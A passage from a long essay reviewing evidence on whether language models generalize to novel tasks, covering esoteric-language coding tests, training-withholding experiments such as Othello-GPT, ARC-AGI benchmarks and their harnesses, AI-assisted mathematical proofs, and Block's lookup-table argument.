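The question about 4,817 rolls in boxes of 36 has a γ of about 5.2, and each extra digit adds 1. When they took γ into account, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. They think only two of the eight simply relied on patterns from training. They tested no model with more than 30 billion parameters, so their reanalysis doesn't cover the leading models, whose performance had hardly dropped in the original analysis.

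The irrelevant statements had a much larger effect, even on o1-preview. But they change both how familiar the question is and what the reader has to work out. Schoolbook exercises rarely include useless information, so a pupil who expects every detail to matter might also subtract the small kiwis.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

By late 2024 the best models scored close to full marks on grade-school problems, so later tests use harder material. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 short programming problems, to be solved in five languages invented as curiosities. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells, change the current cell by one, or handle input, output and loops. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. GitHub lists about 685,000 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare, whose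 programs look like plays.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript. No model solved more than 11 percent of them in any of the invented languages, even with the documentation in the prompt, and adding three solved examples hardly helped.

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models on the same problems in four of the languages. This time the models could run programs any number of times, keep files from one problem to the next and submit up to three solutions per problem. Both studies tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting.

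| Language | One attempt | Up to five rounds of feedback | As an agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6% | 99% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 87 percent as an agent. Earlier in the year, the EsoLang-Bench website had listed 13.8 percent as the best result on Brainfuck, also by an agent with tools. Six agents scored within 7 points of each other on SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real Python projects, but their averages on the new test's invented languages ranged from 11 to 99.7 percent.

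On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the code instead of writing it directly. On one problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly and failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose output was 24,500 characters long and passed every test. When the researchers prohibited this method, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for writing the generators.

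The researchers also tried to pass the method on to weaker agents. Given a written description of it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems. Given a small library of Python helper code that contained no solutions to the test problems, Sonnet solved 64, but Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7.

The agents turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one by writing Python to generate the Brainfuck code, which a defender of the retrieval view could cite as support. But the Python had to follow Brainfuck's rules exactly to generate correct code, and the agents had to work out how to express sorting or multiplication through those rules. The test still does not establish how much the agents already knew about Brainfuck, because a model can learn something about the language from a few thousand public projects.

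### Separating novelty from difficulty

An altered task may also be harder, so a lower score does not show that the model relied on familiarity. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this for arithmetic. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than the same sums in base 10, and base 11 has one more digit symbol to keep track of. Similarly, a musician might transpose a melody in two steps instead of one, by recalling it in the usual key and then shifting each note.

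One remedy is to give both versions to people. If people find them equally hard and a model does not, a difference in difficulty for people can't explain the model's drop. Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM1k. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 of the old problems and 4.4 of the new ones. Other people tried to pick the one new problem out of five and were right 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. The researchers also matched the sizes of the answers and tested two older models trained on data from before GSM8K existed, which did about equally well on both sets. We can therefore be much more confident that familiarity explains the drops on GSM1k than that it explains the drops in base 9. Wu and colleagues expect that people could handle their changed tasks with enough time, but they did not test this.

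Another remedy is to compare the altered task with an easier version that shares its main difficulty. The perfect scores in Python show that the models in Sharma and Chopra's test knew how to solve the problems, but not that Brainfuck differs from Python only in being less familiar. Sharma and Chopra say that languages like Brainfuck are hard by design, and a skilled programmer might also fail to write a long Brainfuck program correctly without running it.

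Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick used a better control in their 2022 study *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*. They gave GPT-3 a list of colors, each with numbers for its red, green and blue content, and asked it to name others. They then rotated the whole color space, so that every name had the wrong numbers but similar colors still had similar numbers. The rotated task is about as hard as the original for someone who relies on the examples, but remembered color codes don't help. GPT-3 did about as well on the rotated version as on the original. It did much worse when the researchers paired names and numbers at random, which left no pattern to find.

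GPT-3 was therefore using the relationships among the colors in the prompt. It may still have done so by choosing the names of nearby examples, which would be interpolation in the loose sense. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that internal representations mainly help to explain this kind of robustness, where behavior persists despite small changes in conditions.

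Extra difficulty is a problem only when interpreting failures. If a model does as well on the altered version as on the original, as Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly did with renamed planning tasks, the extra difficulty makes the result more impressive. Successes are open to doubt because the altered version may not have been new to the model. Wu and colleagues did not try to guarantee that their versions were new, and once researchers publish altered questions, later models can train on them.

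### Training without part of the material

Experimenters who choose the training data can settle both doubts. They know what the model has not seen, and they can give the same test to a second model that was trained on that material. Any difference between the two models' scores then comes from the training data, not from how hard the questions are.

Li and colleagues did this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Players take turns placing a disc on a board of 64 squares. Each disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs change color. Their model, Othello-GPT, is an eight-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). It learned only from lists of randomly chosen legal moves,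 without the rules or a picture of the board, so two neighboring squares were just two different tokens to it.

An Othello game can begin with any of four moves. The researchers removed every game that began with one of them, a quarter of all possible games, and retrained Othello-GPT. It still chose a legal move 99.98 percent of the time. A model relying on stored sequences of moves would have had none for games with the missing opening. The researchers also found that Othello-GPT tracks the discs on the board and that this information affects which moves it predicts.

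The missing games are only partly new. Players can reach the same position by different orders of moves, so some positions from the missing games also occur in the training games. The training games also include examples of discs changing color on every part of the board. Othello-GPT therefore had the evidence it needed to learn all the rules, unlike the networks that Marcus trained only on even numbers. The experiment rules out the explanation that the model stores whole games, and shows that a model can learn rules from some games and apply them in others.

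In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024), Misra and Mahowald deleted every sentence with the construction seen in "a beautiful five days" from a modest collection of text and trained new models on the rest. The construction puts "a" before a plural noun, which is normally an error. The models still learned it, in that they preferred it to scrambled versions such as "a five beautiful days". They had learned it from related expressions such as "a few days", in which "a" also goes with a plural.

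The text left in Misra and Mahowald's training data still contained indirect evidence, as it did when other researchers removed sentences that supported a fact. Whether the construction was new to the models depends on whether we count "a few days" as close to it. Misra and Mahowald can at least test this by removing the related expressions too and seeing whether the models get worse.

### How many tasks a model must see

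Raventós and colleagues, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), varied the number of different tasks in the training data. Each task has a hidden list of weights, w, and turns an input x into the output w · x plus noise. A prompt gives several inputs with their outputs, and the model has to predict the output for another input.

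A model could do this by retrieval. It could store the weights from every training task, compare each task with the examples in the prompt, and use a blend of the best matches:

w_blend = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here wᵢ is the list of weights for training task i, the pairs (xⱼ, yⱼ) are the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The pᵢ add up to 1, so the blend always lies in the convex hull of the stored weights. Suppose each task has only one weight and the training tasks are doubling and tripling. If the prompt gives 5 for 1 and 10 for 2, tripling is the closer match, so this method will predict about 12 for 4. A model that estimated the weight from the examples alone could give the right answer, 20.

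Blending is the best possible method for tasks from training. Small transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks performed almost exactly as well as blending on those tasks but could not solve new ones. Those trained on more than about 2,900 tasks learned in much the same way as a model that never saw the same task twice, and they could solve new tasks, which required departing from blending. At about 2,900 tasks, they had about 44,000 training examples of each task, so they had plenty of opportunity to memorize the tasks.

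This helps interpret a much more pessimistic result. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch to apply two operations to short strings of letters. The first, the shift cipher with a shift of 13, turns APPLE into NCCYR. The second moves the first letter to the end, turning NCCYR into CCYRN. The models wrote out the intermediate string before the answer.

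The models were always right on combinations from training. But after training on three of the four ways to perform two operations in a row, they solved only 0.01 percent of problems that used the fourth, moving the first letter twice. They wrote the correct intermediate step and then the wrong answer. When the researchers trained a model on the two operations in one order and tested it on the other, its answers were right, because the order makes no difference to the result, but its intermediate steps followed the order used in training.

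Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution. They support this with a theorem. If the error on any item is at most B, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that don't overlap. The theorem gives an upper limit on error, so it can't show that a model must fail. When the test tasks never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which is more than the largest possible error. The theorem as stated is also false for a model fitted to the training examples, because a lookup table has no training error but can fail on nearly all new items even if Δ is 0.

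The experiment is sound, but its training data contained at most three combinations of operations. Raventós and colleagues' models also failed on new tasks when they had seen too few. The two kinds of task are too different for the figure of 2,900 to apply to both, but training on only three combinations does little to make a model learn a general way of combining operations. Zhao and colleagues also found that the models quickly learned an unseen combination if it made up as little as 0.015 percent of further training data. The experiment is a good warning that written reasoning steps can be inconsistent with answers, but it is poor evidence about models trained on millions of different tasks.

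### Models trained only on old text

To withhold a task from training, researchers usually have to find all the text they want to remove. Using only text written before a cutoff date is simpler. If a collection really contains nothing written after 1912, it contains no computer programs, no discussions of them and no reworded copies of any modern benchmark.

Several groups now train such models from scratch. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* lists the Ranke-4B project, whose models have 4 billion parameters and cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840 and mentions others, including Talkie-1930 and GPT-1900. A modern model fine-tuned on old books still keeps its modern knowledge.

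A single misdated book or a modern introduction to an old novel could introduce knowledge from after the cutoff, so Luo and colleagues filtered their collection extensively. Instruction tuning carries the same risk because people or models today write the example answers. The researchers therefore restricted those answers to words found in the historical documents.

They also built a test of 2,344 historical events to measure the model's knowledge and check whether it stops at the cutoff. One common check uses surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigns to a description of an event. Surprisal should rise for events after the cutoff. Descriptions of some periods may be harder for any model to predict, so researchers compare the rise with a modern model's results.

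So far, these projects have mostly tested language skills and knowledge of history. To test generalization, someone could explain a small programming language to TypewriterLM and ask it to write a program. A correct program would be good evidence of a new ability, since the training data could not have contained one. A failure would be much less informative, because a model with a 1913 cutoff might simply have been trained on too little text. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model's pretraining collection has about 600 times as many tokens as TypewriterLM's.

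A single cutoff also removes everything later, so researchers can't tell which missing documents mattered. Families of models with yearly cutoffs come closer to isolating them. Economists use these models to make sure that a model asked to forecast past events has not already read about them. ChronoGPT, for example, has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. If one version fails a test and the next passes, the difference must come from the additional training, though a year of text covers many subjects.

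### From small models to large ones

Apart from a few models trained on dated text, the systems in the withholding experiments are tiny by current standards. Their successes show that a model can learn general rules. Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only to predict the next move, learned rules that apply to games it had never seen. These successes do not show that a large language model has learned general rules for any particular subject. GPT-4, though far larger, still failed on the less common cipher shifts.

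Some evidence suggests that the Othello result is not peculiar to one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. But they all learned the same game, whose rules are simple and never change, while most subjects in web text are less orderly.

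Failures in small models are weaker evidence about large language models than successes are. Zhao and colleagues, who trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, say that the difference between training and test data matters, rather than a model's design or size. But making a model larger does not add variety to training data that contains only three combinations of operations. Large language models differ from these small ones in the variety of their training data as well as in size, and Raventós and colleagues' results suggest that this variety can determine whether a model learns to handle new tasks at all.

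Nobody has tested a leading model by withholding a familiar task from its training. To withhold remainders, for example, a company would have to find every exercise, explanation and program that involves them, across trillions of tokens and many languages, and then pay for a second training run. The search would also be unreliable, because the usual filters miss most examples that share only a method.

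## Unpublished puzzles and unsolved problems

Nobody has withheld a familiar task from a leading model's training data, but researchers can test such a model on tasks whose answers were not public when its developers trained it. These include new puzzles that their designers keep secret and unsolved problems in mathematics. The model can't copy the answers, although it may have learned from something similar.

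### Puzzles that nobody should be able to prepare for

Chollet published the first ARC puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, usually three, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. In a simple puzzle, the first grid might contain several shapes and the second only the largest. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colors, which a language model receives as the digits 0 to 9.

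*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's defining feature as that no one can prepare for any task in advance, because each follows a different logic. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only what the designers call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and simple counting, which children usually acquire before the age of four. Two people who tried the original secret puzzles solved 97 and 98 percent of them. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, takes people about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30, but at least two untrained volunteers solved each puzzle.

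The claim about preparation is true of individual secret puzzles, but the puzzles share a format and a set of concepts that people have prepared for from the start. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, wrote a library of grid operations by hand and had a program try combinations of them until one fitted the examples. This solved about 20 percent of the secret puzzles, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In Chollet's terms, much of that success reflects the programmer's knowledge.

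A system can also solve some of the puzzles without having seen any others. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, starts from random values and trains for about 20 minutes on the single puzzle it has to solve. It solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Its designers built some knowledge of grids into its structure, but it had no stored puzzles to retrieve. This shows that retrieval isn't necessary to solve those puzzles, though language models may still use it.

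### Knowledge overfitting

Overfitting normally means that a model has learned the details of its training examples and does badly on new ones. A secret test set exposes this. Chollet and colleagues describe a newer problem they call knowledge overfitting. Reasoning models can adapt to puzzles somewhat different from those they have practiced on. If the secret puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough, a model with enough practice on the public kind can do well on the secret ones without being good at unfamiliar tasks in general.

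Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colors. In its intermediate text, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches ARC's color code. A model that assigned the ten colors to the ten digits at random would get both right about once in 90 attempts, so it had almost certainly learned the code from ARC material.

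This is good evidence that Gemini recognized the format. It is weaker evidence that practice raised its score, because a model could learn the color code from public software and discussions of ARC without training on many puzzles. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much the effect helps or whether developers caused it deliberately.

Even secret puzzles could plausibly resemble a model's training data. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model writes new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and developers train the model on the reasoning that worked. The loop can produce millions of puzzles, so the training data can include similar puzzles for nearly any secret one. Some competitors have openly used a version of this method. The team that won in 2025, with 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles.

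Still, practice on a huge number of puzzles need not produce a model that merely blends them. When Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers on few tasks, the models just blended those tasks, but when they trained them on thousands, the models learned a more general method. Dense practice could have either effect on a model that solves ARC puzzles. Testing the model on problems outside the ARC format would help show which.

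### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, has a completely new format of short games on a 64 by 64 grid with 16 colors. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but gets no explanation of what these actions do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers excluded letters, numbers and recognizable pictures, and avoided resemblances to existing games. They don't publish the games' names, in case these give away the goal. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official tests and 55 private ones for the competition.

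The designers also had a practical test of whether two games were different enough. They counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions put together. If K(A) is the length of the shortest program that solves game A, and K(A, B) the length of the shortest one that solves both, the pair fails when

K(A, B) ≤ ½ (K(A) + K(B))

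This test is much more lenient than it looks. A program that solves both games also solves each of them, so K(A, B) can't be smaller than K(A) or K(B), or than their average. The pair fails only when a single program solves both games and neither has a shorter solution. The programs people write are not the shortest possible, so in practice the test may reject a few more pairs, but it mostly rejects games that are nearly the same. It also compares the games only with one another, not with a model's training data.

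The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people playing for the first time. The penalty for using more actions than the human baseline is quadratic, so an agent that needs twice as many gets about a quarter of the credit for a level. Only moves in the game count, so thinking between them doesn't affect the score. A low score can therefore mean that a model solved many levels but used many actions. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent.

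*Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports a score of 0.26 percent for leading models when the benchmark launched. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score as 0.51 percent at launch and 7.78 percent in early July. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The September results in the table below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

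| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

### What the harness changes

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model each grid, passes on its moves and determines what it can see of the game so far. OpenAI investigated the low score of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory, and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again each time. Once the record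 exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the model summarizes a long record and continues from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. ARC Prize now reports two figures, one for each of two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The Decoder quotes Chollet as accepting general-purpose settings that any customer can use and that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, as long as reports clearly state the settings and costs.

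Neither setting gives the model any information about the games, so the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent comes from a difference in memory during play. The higher figure is the better measure of whether GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because the lower one also depends on how well it can write notes for a successor that has no other information.

Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness called Schema, which has a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far and use it to plan moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games. The model had the same parameters when it scored 13.3 percent, so additional practice on similar games can't explain the difference. A small part of the difference comes from the scoring procedure, since the team reran games that scored below 80 with more reasoning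 and kept the better result. More importantly, people supplied the strategy of writing and testing a program, while the models had to work out the rules of each game.

GPT-6 Astra didn't need that much guidance. ARC Prize observed it describing game mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the state of the game. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, which leaves little room for trial and error.

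Knowledge overfitting could still have contributed to Astra's results. OpenAI had more than five months between the launch and the publication of those results to train on games like the public ones, and it doesn't publish its training data. A model trained on thousands of small grid games might need few moves because it recognizes a door and a key, or a block that slides until it hits something. But it would still have to play each game to learn which mechanics the game uses, how they interact and what counts as winning.

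Open systems provide similar evidence. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that runs without internet access and uses a compressed version of an open Qwen model. Its agents try a few moves at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Its parameters do not change in response to the test games, although one of its final entries used parameters from additional reinforcement learning. The system scored 75.56 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard and 87.22 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

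In the final results announced on December 4, four teams scored above 85 percent on the secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent, compared with the previous year's 24 percent. Chollet told Patel that he would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases of one adapting on the fly to truly novel tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence of such adaptation, but it is less certain that the games were truly novel relative to the training data. Faisal reports that the foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, will target an "invention gap" by requiring new ideas instead of applications of known ones.

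### New results and new methods

Mathematicians make a similar distinction between new results and new methods. A result is new if nobody has proved it before, and a method is new if nobody has used the main idea of the proof before. One can occur without the other. In the late 1940s, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found a new kind of proof of the prime number theorem, which others had proved half a century earlier. Conversely, anyone can produce a new result by multiplying two random 50-digit numbers with the method taught in school.

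Testing a model on an unsolved problem guarantees at most that a correct answer is a new result, and a problem listed as unsolved may already have been solved. Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that records which of them are open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and Weil deleted the announcement. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that contained the answers.

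This was retrieval, and it was useful because a specialist had missed the papers. It also shows the danger of judging novelty by what experts know, since a model's training text contains far more mathematics than any one person has read. A problem can be listed as open on a carefully kept list while its solution is in the training data. Later solutions were new, including OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946 and many people had worked on for decades.

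In February 2026, eleven mathematicians, including Martin Hairer and Daniel Spielman, tried to rule out such mistakes with a test called First Proof. They posted ten questions from their own research along with their unpublished proofs, which stayed encrypted for about a week. Before the release, they tried the questions on leading public models, which produced two correct proofs in single attempts. Google DeepMind's Aletheia system produced six proofs that most of the consulted experts accepted. OpenAI judged that five proofs by an internal model were probably correct, after withdrawing a sixth.

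Keeping the answers secret did not make them all new. A nearly identical proof for one of the two questions that the public models answered was already in the literature, so the models may have retrieved it. A sketch of the proof for a different question had been on Hairer's website, but the public models failed to complete it.

First Proof covered only the last stage of research, because people had already found the questions and knew that each had a proof of about five pages or less. Proofs of that length often use known techniques. The successes are therefore good evidence that models can produce new results, but little evidence about whether they can devise new methods. The successes also date from February, and systems proved much harder theorems in the fall.

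### The proofs of 2026

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day.

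Nobody can have copied this proof from the literature, because mathematicians had searched for one for more than 160 years without success. But thousands of documents state the Riemann hypothesis, many of them word for word, so a search of the training data would classify the question as a duplicate. The measures of closeness discussed earlier apply to inputs or to the wording of answers. They don't measure whether a model could have got an answer from the material near a question, and nobody had managed to get this proof from the thousands of documents that state the hypothesis.

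The proof's existence doesn't show where its ideas came from. Some came from Alpöge, whom Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Checking the proof in Lean doesn't show this either, because Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, not whether its method is new.

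We have to rely on specialists to judge whether a proof's methods are new. OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation is as hard as exactly solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Proofs of this kind typically depend on a construction, which is a procedure for turning any instance of a problem known to be hard into an instance of the new one. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

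This is the best evidence so far that an AI system has produced a new method. Moshkovitz knew the earlier attempts well and would probably have recognized a variation on one of them. The Erdős episode is a reason for some caution, because a construction can be new to specialists in one field and known under another name elsewhere. Outsiders can't search OpenAI's training data for pieces of the construction. But finding an old construction in a distant field and seeing that it settles this conjecture would also be a considerable discovery.

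The Yang–Mills proof is a more mixed case. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof but found that it did not properly credit the human work it rests on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the Existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, November 2026). All mathematicians build on earlier work, and doing so does not make the result less new. But missing credits make a method look more original than it is, and readers who don't know the earlier work can't tell how much the system added.

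OpenAI proved in September that a smooth outside force can make solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow blow up, meaning that speeds become infinite. The result was new, but the origin of the method is disputed. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work.

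Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) gives a very different impression of current models. Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

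The two sets of findings are compatible. Epoch examined what models typically produce, while the famous proofs are the best results of very large efforts, publicized because they succeeded. We don't know how many other problems the same systems attempted without success. Companies also have stronger models than those Epoch could test. Finally, a computer can check a mathematical answer, but no program could check whether Epoch's models had picked out the key finding.

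### Search with checking

This last difference may explain both the successes and the failures. Chollet and colleagues think that current systems can reliably automate a kind of task if the training data covers the relevant knowledge and something can check the answers. The systems then propose a solution, check it and revise it, which Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop. They cite a program by the company Poetiq that runs Gemini 3 Pro in such a loop. It raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 percent, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

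Mathematics meets both conditions, since its literature is enormous and Lean can check a proof. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's organizers said 2026 had shown that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalized them. On this account, a model proposes combinations of known ideas, most of them useless, and the checker finds the one that works.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this can succeed. If each attempt has a probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts is correct is

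1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.9^100, or about once in 38,000 tries. Someone who read one attempt, as Epoch's graders did, would almost certainly see a failure. But OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. If 10,000 agents made ten attempts each, there would be about a 93 percent chance that at least one proof was correct, and a checker would find it. If the checker could also reject each wrong step as it occurred, the proof would take about 111 proposed steps.

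The same arithmetic shows that the search can't be literally exhaustive. If ten moves are possible at each step and the model picks at random, it succeeds once in 10^100 attempts, and no feasible number of agents would make up for that. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from raising the chance of a good step from 10 to 90 percent. Lean doesn't do this, because it only rejects invalid steps, and most valid steps lead nowhere. Checking alone also did little for GPT-4, which still failed most of the renamed Blocks World problems after repeated corrections.

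The model's proposals might themselves come from approximate retrieval. At each step, it could adapt an argument from its training data that resembles the current situation. This probably describes much of what happens in a long proof, and much of what mathematicians do. It would explain why Epoch's models, which had no checker to reject their first ideas, reused existing ideas.

A model searching for a new proof does more than retrieve. The intermediate claims in a new proof are also new, so by the middle of the search the model is proposing steps for situations that no document describes. It also has to use the results of earlier steps and failed attempts, which were not in its training data. In Chollet's terms, the search is building a new program rather than filling in a stored template, even if every piece is old.

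A critic can still argue that credit for the achievement belongs to the combination of model, checker and computing power, not to the model alone. That is reasonable, and the distinction matters for predicting how a model will do without a checker. The ARC-AGI-3 games are an intermediate case. GPT-6 Astra had to design its own tests, and no program told it whether its theory of a game was correct, but the next grid showed whether its prediction was right.

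If Moshkovitz is right, the recombination of known ideas explains the Unique Games proof least well. Her judgment doesn't rule it out, since any construction consists of smaller operations that mathematicians already know. To show that recombination was enough, someone would have to identify the pieces and explain how a search could have put them together. Otherwise "recombined ideas" has the same weakness as "in distribution", because people can apply it to any proof once they have seen it.

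## The argument from unbounded generalization to internal structure

After a single new proof, people can still argue about where its pieces came from. The argument from unbounded generalization relies on quantity instead. It runs as follows:

- The model correctly answers a vast number of inputs of some kind.
- Most of those inputs are not in, or close to, its training data (the novelty premise).
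- No store of answers that fits in the model could supply correct answers to such inputs.
- Therefore the model computes the answers using internal structure.

"Internal structure" means any part of the model's processing that derives the answer from the parts of the question, such as a procedure for carrying digits. The model also has to derive the answer itself. If it passes a sum to a calculator program, its answer shows only that it can use a calculator. Writing out intermediate steps is acceptable, because the written text only stores the digits and the model still has to add them.

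### Block's machine

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation by looking up its replies. A large team of programmers lists every string of sentences that people could type in an hour, and keeps the strings in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine looks for strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on. Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes.

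Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly. The machine has that capacity but no intelligence, so how a system produces its responses must matter. The argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. Block considers the objection that an hour's conversation allows about 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe, and replies that this is irrelevant to a claim about the concept of intelligence.

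The table's size matters for a real language model because we want to know how an existing system of known size gets its answers, and that system can't be using a table larger than the universe. The argument from unbounded generalization is therefore compatible with Block's. Block shows that behavior alone never proves how a system works, and the argument adds a fact about the system's size. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued similarly in 2007 that a conversational test can provide statistical proof, though not logical proof, because physics limits how much any agent can store.

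The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the same point against language models in 2020. Yetman quotes them as saying that a model "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs" to respond coherently to unfamiliar inputs. They took this as a reason to doubt that a model trained only on text could respond this way. But if a model does respond correctly to enough unfamiliar inputs, the same reasoning shows that it hasn't memorized the pairs.

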